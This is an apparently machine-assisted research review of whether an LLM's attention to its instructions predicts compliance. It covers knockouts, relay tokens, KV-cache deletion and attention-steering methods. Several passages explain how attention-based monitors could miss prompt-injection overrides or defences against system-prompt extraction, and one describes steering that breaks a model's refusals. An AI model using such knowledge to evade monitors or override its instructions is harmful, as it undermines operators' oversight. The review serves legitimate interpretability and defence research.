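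Presumably the early layers had already copied what mattered into other tokens' vectors, and the later attention added little. Ordinary words can behave similarly. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger phrase that makes a text-only model change language. Blocking attention to the phrase in late layers alone did nothing, and the trigger's effect weakened only as the block extended back towards layer 17. In *METER* (2026), stopping the answer options from attending to the evidence in layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-4B cut accuracy from 82.7 to 57.9 per cent on questions about what caused what. The same block hardly affected two other kinds of question, so the layers that matter may depend on the task.

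This is evidence against the causal claim, at least for attention in late layers. Qi and colleagues measured attention to instructions in the last four layers, and Li and colleagues averaged it over all layers, so both measures may include much attention that has no effect. That attention could still correlate with compliance. Tarasov and colleagues' token is also unusual, because it was optimised to store text and placed at the very start of the prompt, where attention sinks form anyway. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) describes training a token to stand in for a system prompt, and repeating the experiment with such a token would be a closer test.

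### Instructions that arrive through other tokens

The opposite failure depends on relay tokens, which already contain information from the instruction. Language models store the keys and values of tokens they have processed in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) gave a model a family name followed by a passage that did not mention it, then kept only the passage's keys and values and reused them in a new prompt. No token in the new prompt could attend to the name, but the model still output it for 35 of the 100 names tested. It never output the name when the original text had not included it.

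Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested how much a model depends on reading a question directly. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, meaning that it takes images as well as text. In some prompts the question came before the image and in others after it. They then blocked the last position in the prompt, where the model starts its answer, from reading the question, the image, or a random stretch of text as long as the question or image, in all 36 layers. These are the results on 250 yes-or-no items:

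| What the last position could not read | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked (accuracy) | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Random text | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

Only the drops of 5.6 and 9.6 points were statistically distinguishable from zero. When the question came after the image, the model did rely on reading the question directly. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the partial drop in accuracy to the punctuation and formatting words after the question, which already carried information from it and were still available to the last position. That is plausible, but the model also had little accuracy to lose. If guessing gets about half of these items right, the model started less than 9 points above guessing and lost most of that margin.

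When the question came before the image, it made no difference whether the model could read the question directly. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model was answering from the image instead. Relay tokens may also have played a part, since image tokens that come after the question can read it and may have passed some of it on to the answer. Their vectors did change, with an average similarity to the vectors for the image alone of 0.86, compared with 0.91 when the question came last and they could not read it. But the model also answered worse when the question came first. The full benchmark groups questions in fours, and the model got all four right 27.0 per cent of the time, compared with 35.1 per cent when the question came last.

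A model that had ignored the question would have produced the same null result. Even a well-controlled knockout therefore cannot show whether an instruction arrived by another route or had no effect, unless researchers also look at behaviour. The same is true of a monitor that finds low attention to a system prompt. Putting the question first resembles putting a system prompt before a long document, but these prompts contained about 2,300 image tokens, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, did equally well in both orders. The result is a reason for caution about system prompts, but it does not measure how much they depend on relays.

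Text-only models can depend more on intermediate tokens relaying information than on the last token reading it directly. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 such models on multiple-choice questions about a passage, with the answer options after the passage. Blocking only the option tokens from reading the passage reduced average accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, to 42.5 per cent, even though the last token could still read the passage directly.

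Models may also have more than one way to read the same information. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a vision-language model normally used 32 heads at one position to read a letter from an image. When researchers blocked those heads from the image, 88.2 per cent of answers survived, because the model had already read the letter at earlier tokens. Only 32.6 per cent survived when the researchers blocked one of those earlier tokens and every token after it.

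Shi and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that other tokens relay instructions about what to do. In one set of tasks, the scene stays the same but the goal varies, so the robot cannot work out what to do from the image alone. π0.5 normally succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time on these tasks. Its success rate was 96.5 per cent when its action tokens could not attend to the instruction, but only 11.5 per cent when image and text tokens could not attend to each other beforehand. We would expect this if the image tokens carried the instruction, although blocking early attention clearly does other damage too.

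OpenVLA, a different robot model, failed completely on all four task sets when its action tokens could not attend to the prompt. The block also covered the fixed wording around the instruction, so losing the instruction may not have been the only cause of the failure. Shi and colleagues found that robot models often ignore fine changes to an instruction, so success at a task is weak evidence that the model followed the words. Still, the contrast between the two models suggests that a threshold for low instruction attention in one model may not make sense for another.

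*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing obedience by telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only chat model, to lie in answer to factual questions. Chat software inserts a few markers between the user's text and the model's answer to end the user's turn and start the assistant's. In a test on 200 examples, stopping these markers from attending to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12 made the model worse at lying. Without this intervention, the last token picks up the information from the markers around layer 13.

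This could mislead detectors such as Hung and colleagues', which measure attention at the last token. A head in a later layer might attend to the markers and hardly at all to the instruction, even when the model follows the instruction. Huan and colleagues did not see the same use of the markers when the model told the truth, so the route may depend on the instruction. In their example, "Tell a lie" comes immediately before the question. A system prompt could be thousands of tokens from the answer, which leaves many more tokens that could relay its instructions.

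Relays can also hide the influence of material that the model should ignore. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave vision-language models a question about one image along with several irrelevant images. In Qwen2.5-VL, the position that produces the answer gave more than 90 per cent of its attention to text, and adding five irrelevant images barely changed this. But the text tokens had attended to those images. Blocking that attention in layers 9 to 17 fixed 47 per cent of the errors that the extra images had caused and made only 5 per cent of correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between the images fixed 10 per cent of the errors and made 57 per cent of correct answers wrong. If planted instructions in a document spread in the same way, which the study did not test, attention from the answer to the attacker's text could look normal during an override.

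### Where the content of an instruction collects

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) investigates which other tokens might carry an instruction in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of text-only models. Each prompt was a short instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym.", followed by a word or sentence to apply it to.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues saved the vectors at the punctuation mark that ended the instruction. Then they ran the model again with a filler token in place of the instruction and patched the saved vectors into the filler token's position. The model ranked the correct answer higher, so the vectors at the punctuation mark contained usable information about the whole instruction. A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model must have formed this summary before it processed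 the word or sentence that followed. The researchers call these summaries instruction vectors, and found them both in models trained to follow instructions and in the base models those were made from.

Patching two layers at once often helped more than the combined gains from patching each alone. For a question about whether an animal can fly, for example, patching layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than patching them separately. An experiment that patches or blocks one layer at a time could therefore underestimate the effect of an instruction vector.

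They also traced routes through the 1-billion-parameter models by following the most heavily attended token at each step. More of the routes that favoured the correct answer started at the final punctuation mark than at any other token. The exception was a two-sentence instruction, made up of a question about whether an animal can fly and a request to answer yes or no. For that instruction, more of these routes started at the first full stop than at any other token. This method assumes that attention shows where information flows, so it gives weaker evidence than the patching.

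Among these experiments, this one is especially close in layout to a system prompt, because the model is text-only and the instruction comes first. But the instructions are short, the prompts have no separate system role, and a higher rank for the right answer is not the same as obedience. The two-sentence example hints that a model reading a long system prompt might store a summary of each rule at the full stop that ends it. Attention to those full stops would then be attention to the rules. A measure that excludes punctuation as noise would miss it, and one that averages over all instruction tokens would dilute it.

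By the later layers, the effect of an instruction may already be in the last token's vector. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, compared ways of adapting prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model, on the task of labelling online comments. They took the last prompt token's vector at layer 20 under one prompt and patched it into a run with another. This moved the next-token probabilities about 83 or 92 per cent of the way to those of the first prompt, depending on which pair of methods they compared. The remaining layers could still attend to the second prompt, but this had little effect, so a detector that used only attention in those layers would identify the wrong prompt.

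In the same study, blocking attention to an optimised instruction removed all the improvement it had brought. This is consistent with the evidence for relays. A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, so if no later token can read an instruction in any layer, relays cannot form and the instruction cannot affect the answer. Aleksandrov and colleagues also found that adding meaningless padding of the same length changed the model's internal vectors considerably and made its answers worse, so large internal changes after adding an instruction are not evidence that the model is using it.

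Zhang and colleagues gave two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, an image and a text that supported different answers, then an instruction to use one of them. They found that the instruction tokens gather information from the image and text. Blocking the answer from reading the image or text directly had little effect, while blocking the instruction tokens from reading them did much more harm. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the instruction tokens' vectors in deeper layers already favoured the source the model went on to use. Blocking the answer from reading the instruction tokens in those layers sharply reduced compliance.

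High attention to the instruction would be informative here, because the instruction tokens hold the decision. However, this depends on the instruction coming last. Tokens in a system prompt at the start cannot attend to the user's text or a document that follows, so they cannot contain information from it. Operators who repeat an instruction at the end of the prompt might see a similar effect, but the result does not carry over to an ordinary system prompt.

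Zhang and colleagues also found that a few heads were responsible for much of the model's compliance. Switching off 40 of them, about 5 per cent of the total, cut compliance by around 60 percentage points when the instruction was to use the text, while switching off random heads made little difference. Yet switching off 30 of these heads only lowered the model's score from 66.4 to 65.3 per cent on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, such as word limits. Heads that matter for one kind of instruction may therefore be irrelevant to another, so an operator who monitors a fixed set of heads would need to test that set separately on each rule in the system prompt.

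### Knocking out a system prompt

It is hard to find a published study that blocks a text-only chat model from reading its system prompt and then scores whether the model still obeys it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes the system prompt among the regions it blocks, but it tests multiplication and counting rather than obedience. A study of obedience could compare blocking only the answer tokens from reading the system prompt with blocking every token after it. When only the answer tokens are blocked, tokens between the system prompt and the answer can still act as relays, reading the instruction and passing its content on. The difference in compliance would therefore show how much the model depends on relays.

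Research on saving memory offers a partial substitute for knockout experiments. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that delete some of a prompt's stored keys and values, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Later tokens cannot attend to the deleted entries, much as in a knockout. They deleted entries only from the system prompt, which contained a defence telling the model not to reveal its instructions and a directive from IFEval.

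When the defence came first, the models generally kept following the directive even after losing most of the system prompt's entries, but they soon began to reveal their instructions when a user asked. The methods had tended to delete more of the defence than of the directive. When the directive came first, the models quickly got worse at following it. At the most extreme levels of deletion, they revealed less of their instructions again, apparently because too little of the text remained for them to repeat. An operator who saw only that the models weren't revealing their instructions might wrongly conclude that the defence was working.

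These results give limited support to the causal claim, since models do disregard instructions when they lose access to enough of them. They do not show how much attention to an instruction is needed for a model to follow it. The deletion methods choose tokens by their own criteria, and the remaining tokens' representations were computed with access to the earlier parts of the system prompt, so they could still carry information from the deleted tokens.

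Which tokens were kept also mattered. One method deleted entries almost evenly from the defence and the directive, yet the models still followed both badly. Protecting a few hand-picked keywords from deletion, without keeping more entries overall, made the defence work better and weakened the directive only slightly. Chen and colleagues concluded that the methods, including those that use attention to decide what to keep, failed to identify the entries that carried the meaning of the instructions.

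## Does making a model attend more make it comply more?

In attention steering, the reverse of a knockout, researchers increase the model's attention to its instructions while it runs and check whether it follows them more often.

### PASTA and the choice of heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such method, PASTA, designed to let users emphasise part of a prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on everything outside the marked text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. A marked instruction that had 0.10 of the weight ends up with 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.009), or about 0.92.

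To choose the heads, the researchers steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and ranked the heads by how well the model performed. They kept only the heads that ranked near the top on every task, which left between 25 and 86 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads, depending on the cutoff. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that this search takes about two hours, compared with one or two minutes for its own selection method.

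One task was to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60.0 to 96.6 per cent, or to 88.2 per cent when the attention heads to steer were chosen using only other tasks. Putting asterisks around the instruction instead lowered the rate to 18.6 per cent. With GPT-J, another early model, PASTA raised valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 per cent, but the share of answers with the right occupation fell from 25.1 to 18.6 per cent. Steering every head in LLaMA-7B gave worse results on this task than no steering.

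### How InstaBoost works

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues introduced InstaBoost in June 2025 and later revised their paper, now titled *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. InstaBoost adds a constant $B$ to the attention score of every instruction token, in every head and layer, before the softmax. This multiplies each instruction token's exponential by $M = e^B$. If a head's instruction attention was $A$, it becomes:

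$$A' = \frac{MA}{MA + (1 - A)}$$

Suppose the instruction receives 0.10 of the attention weight and $B$ is ln 4, so $M$ is 4. Its share rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.31, and the share for the rest of the text falls from 0.90 to 0.69.

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, had proposed a month earlier, also steers every head but sets a minimum. If a head's instruction attention is below a target, SpotLight multiplies the instruction tokens' exponentials by the target divided by the current value. The three methods treat the same head very differently:

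| Instruction attention before | InstaBoost, $M$ = 4 | SpotLight, target 0.10 | PASTA, if it selects the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A head that gives the instruction almost no attention still gives it almost none under InstaBoost, so Guardieiro and colleagues think there is no need to select heads. SpotLight changes those heads the most, though some of them presumably serve other functions.

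The effect also depends on whether the boosted text includes the opening marker. If a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the marker, 0.10 to the instruction and 0.20 to some data, boosting only the instruction's words by a factor of 4 raises their share to 0.31. Boosting the marker as well raises the instruction's share only to 0.12 and lowers the data's to 0.06.

### The theory of competing rules

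Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effect with an earlier framework, Logicbreaks, which treats a transformer layer as a reasoner applying if–then rules. The model holds a set of established facts, and a rule applies when its conditions are among them. Some rules come from the instruction ("if the question is about medicine, refuse") and others from the context ("if the user is a doctor, answer"). With $m$ instruction rules and $k$ context rules applying at once, the attention weights are:

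$$\text{each instruction rule: } \frac{M}{mM + k}, \qquad \text{each context rule: } \frac{1}{mM + k}$$

Each rule adds its conclusion to the model's state in proportion to its weight. A fact counts as established if its total reaches two thirds, and as absent if the total is one third or less.

They prove that boosting makes two kinds of override harder: erasing an established fact, and forcing in a fact that the instruction doesn't support. The minimum strength the competing text needs grows by a factor of $(mM + k)/(m + k)$. With five instruction rules, five context rules and $M$ = 4, that factor is 2.5. With one instruction rule and 99 context rules, it is only 1.03. The framework also treats the record of each past step as a competing rule, so the protection shrinks as the answer gets longer. Overrides become "exponentially harder", as the paper puts it, only while instruction rules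 make up a reasonable share of the rules that apply. For a third kind of override, where the context cancels an instruction rule's conclusion, the guarantee can disappear if enough context rules apply.

The same formula predicts over-focus, where the model follows the instruction but loses track of the user's question. Suppose one instruction rule and nine context rules apply, and the model scales every contribution by 10. Without a boost, each context rule contributes 10 ÷ 10 = 1. With $M$ = 4, it contributes 10 ÷ 13, or about 0.77, which is enough to establish a fact. With $M$ = 10, it contributes 10 ÷ 19, or about 0.53, which isn't enough. The model may then miss something in the user's text that it needs to answer well.

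These proofs assume that all applicable rules get equal attention scores, that the others score much lower, that $B$ is smaller than this gap, and that each value vector writes exactly its rule's conclusion. Heads in real language models fit these assumptions less well, since many put most of their weight on a sink and some instructions arrive through relay tokens. Guardieiro and colleagues tested the predictions on a small network trained to apply such rules. As they raised $B$ to 2.5 ($M$ of about 12), it took more repetitions of the attack text to make the network forget facts or skip rules, and accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. This supports the theory in the setting it describes, but is weaker evidence about a chatbot with a system prompt.

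### Fifteen tasks

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B and 15 tasks. It compared InstaBoost with prompting alone, with PASTA and SpotLight, and with latent steering, which changes the model's internal vectors directly. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Method | Persona (4 tasks) | Emotion (6) | Jailbreaking (2) | Questions (2) | Toxicity (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
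| Instruction in the prompt | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Linear latent steering | 58.0 | 27.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstaBoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

InstaBoost did better than the same instruction in an ordinary prompt on ten tasks, equally well on four and slightly worse on one. Some gains were large, such as the rise in success from 50 to 92 per cent when the instruction was to sound afraid. Results on the two question-answering tasks did not improve, probably because telling a model to answer correctly adds little if it doesn't know the answer.

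InstaBoost did worse than prompting alone on toxicity, so Guardieiro and colleagues' claim that it never harms performance isn't quite right, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The lack of harm elsewhere is partly due to how they tuned the method. They chose $M$ from a range of 1 to 20, and $M$ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, so the tuning could switch InstaBoost off wherever it didn't help. PASTA, by contrast, had a fixed strength and a fixed rule for selecting heads.

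I would not count the jailbreaking result as evidence of instruction following, although it looks like the most impressive result. The instruction told the model to begin with "Sure," and answer even if the response might be harmful, but the score came from a classifier that checked only whether the output was harmful.

In the two printed examples, the boosted model neither starts with "Sure," nor does what the user asked. One reply begins "I am a malicious actor". In the summary results, a random steering vector scores 82.5 per cent on these tasks, higher than any deliberate method. Some other latent-steering figures in that summary don't match the task-by-task results, so this one may be a mistake. If it is correct, almost any large disturbance can stop the model from refusing.

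Boosting attention more strongly lowers the quality of the output. On the sadness task, average fluency on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.82 with prompting alone, 1.48 with InstaBoost and 1.04 with SpotLight. When asked how it would define art, the model steered by SpotLight with a target of 0.4 described its own sorrow and never mentioned art. With InstaBoost, the model's answer to the same question stayed relevant even at $M$ = 19.

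### Other models and other levers

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 0.10 for all of them. On IFEval, the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction rose for all seven, for example from 42 to 51 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49 to 55 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 per cent with SpotLight, compared with 18.2 per cent without it. SpotLight did not improve compliance with instructions to be helpful or supportive.

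The IFEval baselines are oddly low, however. Llama 3.1 8B followed 55 per cent of individual instructions without steering and 62 per cent with it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.4 per cent for the unsteered model, even under a stricter scoring rule. Venkateswaran and Contractor had used another model to rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, which may explain the gap. If so, SpotLight made up for only part of the drop in compliance that the rewriting caused.

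They also found that PASTA can make a model follow only half of an instruction. They told models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In one test, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request under PASTA.

Zeng and colleagues studied direct conflicts between instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. Without steering, their three models obeyed the system prompt at most 17.8 per cent of the time. Increasing attention to the system prompt's instruction and reducing attention to the user's raised this to between 58 and 79 per cent, which is good evidence that attention can determine which instruction a model follows.

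Their own method, V-Steer, did better in every setting without changing the attention calculation. It multiplies the stored value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25, in heads where the user's instruction has more influence on the first word of the answer. A token in the system's instruction with an attention weight of 0.10 contributes as much as it would have with a weight of 0.35, but a monitor reading that head would still record 0.10. The edit may change attention weights in later layers, but it need not raise them. A model's compliance can therefore improve greatly without a matching increase in attention to the instruction.

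V-Steer has side effects too. Applying it to all heads instead of only the selected ones barely changed compliance, but raised the rate of repetitive, broken output from 0.02 to 0.29 per cent. When Zeng and colleagues boosted the whole system message and suppressed the whole user message, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. A gentler setting kept the score at 64.2 per cent and still raised compliance from 6.8 to 60.6 per cent. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) addresses the same trade-off by adjusting the steering strength at each step of the answer.

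Like a knockout, a boost needs a control, such as an equal boost to some other text. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran such a control on Pythia-160m, a very small model. He measured how quickly the trace of a prompt fades from the model's internal vectors as more text follows, with a larger exponent meaning faster fading. In the last layer measured, boosting the prompt cut the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, while boosting an equally long stretch of later text cut it only to 0.53. The control had a larger effect in layer 6 than in the last layer, cutting the exponent from 0.56 to 0.34, while boosting the prompt cut it to 0.11. So most of the effect, but not all, was specific to the prompt.

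That experiment measured how well the model remembered the prompt, not whether it followed instructions. In a separate test, Xiang found that a mild boost increased instruction adherence and only slightly worsened text prediction, but also led to answers that echoed the instruction. Such answers may pass an automatic check and still be useless to the user.

### From boosted attention to ordinary failures

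These experiments support the claim that increasing attention to an instruction can make a model follow it more often. But a monitor also needs the runs with less instruction attention to be the ones that fail when nobody intervenes. That may not hold even if increasing attention improves compliance. Similarly, painkillers reduce pain, but people who have taken them are often in more pain than people who haven't.

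Suppose a model gives easy instructions 0.10 of its attention and follows them 95 per cent of the time, and gives hard ones 0.30 and follows them 60 per cent of the time. Boosting attention to the hard instructions might raise compliance with them to 75 per cent. But in ordinary use, the model would fail more often on the instructions it attends to more, and a monitor that flagged low attention would mostly flag the easy ones. Some studies of models that aren't under attack have found high attention to constraints alongside failure to follow them.

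Context length can mislead a monitor in a similar way. Xiang points out that if a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt's share would shrink as the text grew. A 20-token instruction would get 20 per cent of the weight in a context of 100 tokens and 2 per cent in a context of 1,000, whether or not the model was still following it.

Steering also changes more than a typical detector measures. InstaBoost and SpotLight increase attention to the instruction from every later token, including those in the user's text, so some of the benefit may come from relay tokens that pick up more of the instruction. A detector that reads only the last token of the prompt would miss this. V-Steer edits the stored values after the model has processed the prompt, so its success is better evidence that the information answer tokens read directly still matters.

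*HIPO* (2026) trained a model to comply with system prompts and found that the model then attended more to them at the start of its answers, although the training objective did not include attention. This fits the idea that attention and compliance are linked, but training changes the whole network, so the extra attention could be a by-product of whatever made the model more compliant.

A closer test would take naturally occurring failures where instruction attention was low, raise it only to the level typical of successful runs with similar prompts, and count how many failures disappear. Researchers could also lower attention in successful runs to the level seen in failures. SpotLight comes close to the first test because it intervenes only when attention is low, but Venkateswaran and Contractor chose its target of 0.10 rather than measuring it in successful runs. Zeng and colleagues show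 a failure in which the later layers concentrated attention on the user's conflicting instruction, but this is only one example, so we can't tell from it how often failures look like that.

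## Does attention predict compliance when nobody is attacking?

If instruction attention showed whether a model was complying, it should be lower in ordinary failures, with no attacker involved, than in successful runs. Three studies measured attention and outcomes together, and each got a different result:

| Study | Task | What counts as failure | Attention to the instruction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
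| Li and colleagues | Writing under rules such as word limits | Breaking the rules | Lower |
| Qi and colleagues | Solving maths problems under added rules | A wrong answer to the problem | Higher |
| *Beyond Linear Decodability* | Controlling a simulated robot | Not picking up the object named | No clear difference |

These results are mainly evidence about the weakest claim, that attention correlates with compliance, because none of the studies fixed a threshold and tested it on new inputs.

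### Reasoning before answering

Li and colleagues compared how models performed when they answered directly and when they were told to reason step by step first. Reasoning lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B lost about 16 percentage points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4. Mixtral, the exception, gained 3.4 points.

To find out why, they had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that state a constraint. Constraint attention is the attention weight on those tokens, averaged over the tokens, all heads and all layers. They measured it while the model wrote its answer, and compared the values with and without reasoning. In most cases, constraint attention was lower when the model reasoned first. On average, it fell more where reasoning had made compliance worse than where reasoning had improved it, particularly in early and middle layers.

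This supports a correlation, and a strength of the design is that both runs have the same constraints, so a hard instruction is hard in both. But the paper shows the size of the drop only in plots, for two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and gives no error rate for single cases. Li and colleagues call lower constraint attention "predictive" of these failures without testing it as a predictor. The remedy that worked best overall is a classifier, trained separately for each model, that predicts whether reasoning will help, typically with 75 to 92 per cent accuracy. It doesn't use attention, and an attention-based warning should at least be compared with it.

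Length may also explain much of the drop. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt and everything it has written so far. During a 100-token answer, each prompt token gets an average weight of about 0.0069. If 300 tokens of reasoning come before the answer, that average falls to 0.0022, even though the model treats the constraints exactly as before. Comparing helpful and harmful reasoning is more informative, because both include the extra text, and Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance.

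However, failing to follow an instruction can change the length of the answer. In the same example without reasoning, a model that ignores a word limit and writes 300 tokens instead of 100 would have an average weight of 0.0046, a third lower. The low attention would then result from breaking the rule rather than explain why the model broke it.

Some of the failures are also doubtful. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write an Italian haiku without commas. It did, but the response counted as a failure because the reasoning before the poem contained commas. In another, the model had to repeat the user's request without using commas. With reasoning, it copied one more sentence than it had without reasoning, and that sentence contained a comma. Copying text presumably requires attending to it closely, so low attention to the prompt probably doesn't explain that mistake.

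### Following the rules and failing the task

Qi and colleagues took problems that a model could already solve and turned features of its correct answer, such as the length, the method or the absence of a certain word, into explicit constraints. They then gave the model each problem again with five of these constraints added. The earlier answer already met all five, so they should not have made the problem harder, but on maths the 21 models solved only 65.3 to 97.8 per cent of the problems they had solved before.

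In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs while using at least 18 sentences, clear headings and a given method, and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly worked out the three numbers as 40, 36 and 46 but gave the total as 86 instead of 122, even though the constraints allowed a correct answer. In a separate test that required between 1 and 16 keywords, models met the keyword constraints more than 94 per cent of the time on average but solved only about 84 per cent of the problems.

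Qi and colleagues' constraint attention score uses a head's high-attention set, which is the smallest set of tokens that holds half the head's attention weight. The score is the constraint tokens' share of that set divided by their share of the whole context. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are as common in the set as in the whole context.

Across seven models, the score was higher in failed maths cases than in successful ones at most steps of the answer, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues plot the two curves but don't quantify the difference. They suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with solving the problem.

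A model could attend closely to the rules, follow all of them and still get the sum wrong. A monitor that treated high attention as a sign of compliance would then be right, despite the wrong answer. To test whether attention predicts compliance, Qi and colleagues would have had to compare the score between answers that met the constraints and answers that broke them.

The score also rises with the length of the context. If 50 constraint tokens make up 10 per cent of the high-attention set, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1 in a context of 500 tokens and 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2 in a context of 1,000. Failed cases could score higher for this reason alone if they had longer problems or longer answers.

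To check whether longer instructions could explain the lost accuracy, Qi and colleagues reworded problems to match the length of the constrained prompts without adding constraints. They describe the resulting loss as negligible, but it looks larger than that. Qwen2.5-7B failed 7.3 per cent of the problems it had originally solved when the wording was longer, compared with 13.5 per cent when constraints were added. In five of the six models tested, the longer wording alone caused at least about half as much loss as the constraints. Some of the apparent interference from the constraints may therefore be sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

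### Reading an instruction and doing something else

The robot models in *Beyond Linear Decodability* often repeat a task from their training regardless of the instruction. They process the instruction through cross-attention, in which image tokens attend to the text separately from the rest of the input. The attention weights on the text therefore sum to nearly 1 whether or not the robot follows the instruction, and only how they are split among the words can vary. The researchers measured the weight on the words that distinguish one instruction from another.

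They tried each of 24 instructions from 12 grasping scenes 20 times with two versions of a model called OpenWAM. The Spearman rank correlation between attention and success rate, which can range from −1 to 1, was −0.010, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.250 to 0.212. A weak relationship in either direction is still possible, and according to the paper, the interval is too wide to establish independence. The analysis also pools the two versions without adjusting for the difference between them, averages over all 720 attention heads, and covers only the first step of the model's computation.

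The effects of training don't give a consistent direction either:

| Training | Change in attention to the distinguishing words | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates on paired instructions | No significant change | 11.1 to 47.8% |
| 50,000 updates on a larger set of paired instructions | Down 21% | No complete results on the same tasks |
| Training image tokens to mark the named object | Up 17% | 5.1 to 65.1% |

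In the first two rows, the fall in attention and the measured improvement in obedience come from different versions of the model, so together they don't show that obedience improved while attention fell. The last row comes from another set of tasks. *HIPO* offers a cleaner comparison. It found that attention to system prompts rose after training, and it used the same 200 prompts before and after, so differences in prompt length or difficulty cannot explain the rise.

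All three kinds of robot training changed which parts of the image attended to the distinguishing words. After the training in the last row, patches showing the named object gave those words about 27 per cent more attention than patches showing other objects, up from about 3 per cent more beforehand. Even this measure did not show which instructions would succeed, as its correlation with success in the 48 observations was −0.021, with a similarly wide interval. A measure can therefore change when a model becomes more obedient without helping to judge whether the model will follow a particular instruction.

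The image tokens' vectors were somewhat more informative. The researchers trained a probe to identify the object named in the instruction from these vectors. After adjusting for the version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in the probe's accuracy was associated with about three times the odds of success, although this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Amplifying the instruction's signal in the vectors raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent. This suggests that the untrained model had already read the instruction, but that a tendency learned in training outweighed it. Attention to the words would not reveal this kind of failure, because it happens after the model has read them.

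### Instruction drift and attention decay

Instruction drift is a gradual loss of compliance over a long conversation. A popular explanation is attention decay, in which the system prompt gets a shrinking share of the attention weight as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, looked for both drift and attention decay. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a different system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced the next message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the system prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within the eight rounds and began to adopt the other chatbot's instructions.

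Li, Liu and colleagues measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and plotted one head over 12 conversations. Its attention to the system prompt stayed roughly constant within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would have fallen with every new token, so the conversation's growing length does not fully explain this head's pattern. The researchers wrote that they had shown "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay, and they measured the two in different models.

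They also tried boosting attention to the system prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model, with a formula that multiplies low attention by more than high attention. This reduced drift but also somewhat reduced general knowledge. The boost worked better than repeating the system prompt early in the conversation, but repetition worked better later. If attention decay were the main cause of drift, the boost should have been most useful late, when attention had presumably fallen furthest. However, the comparison is confounded because repeating the prompt also gives the model more instruction tokens to attend to. Similarly, Xiang found that in conversations with several turns, a boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant boost of the same average size.

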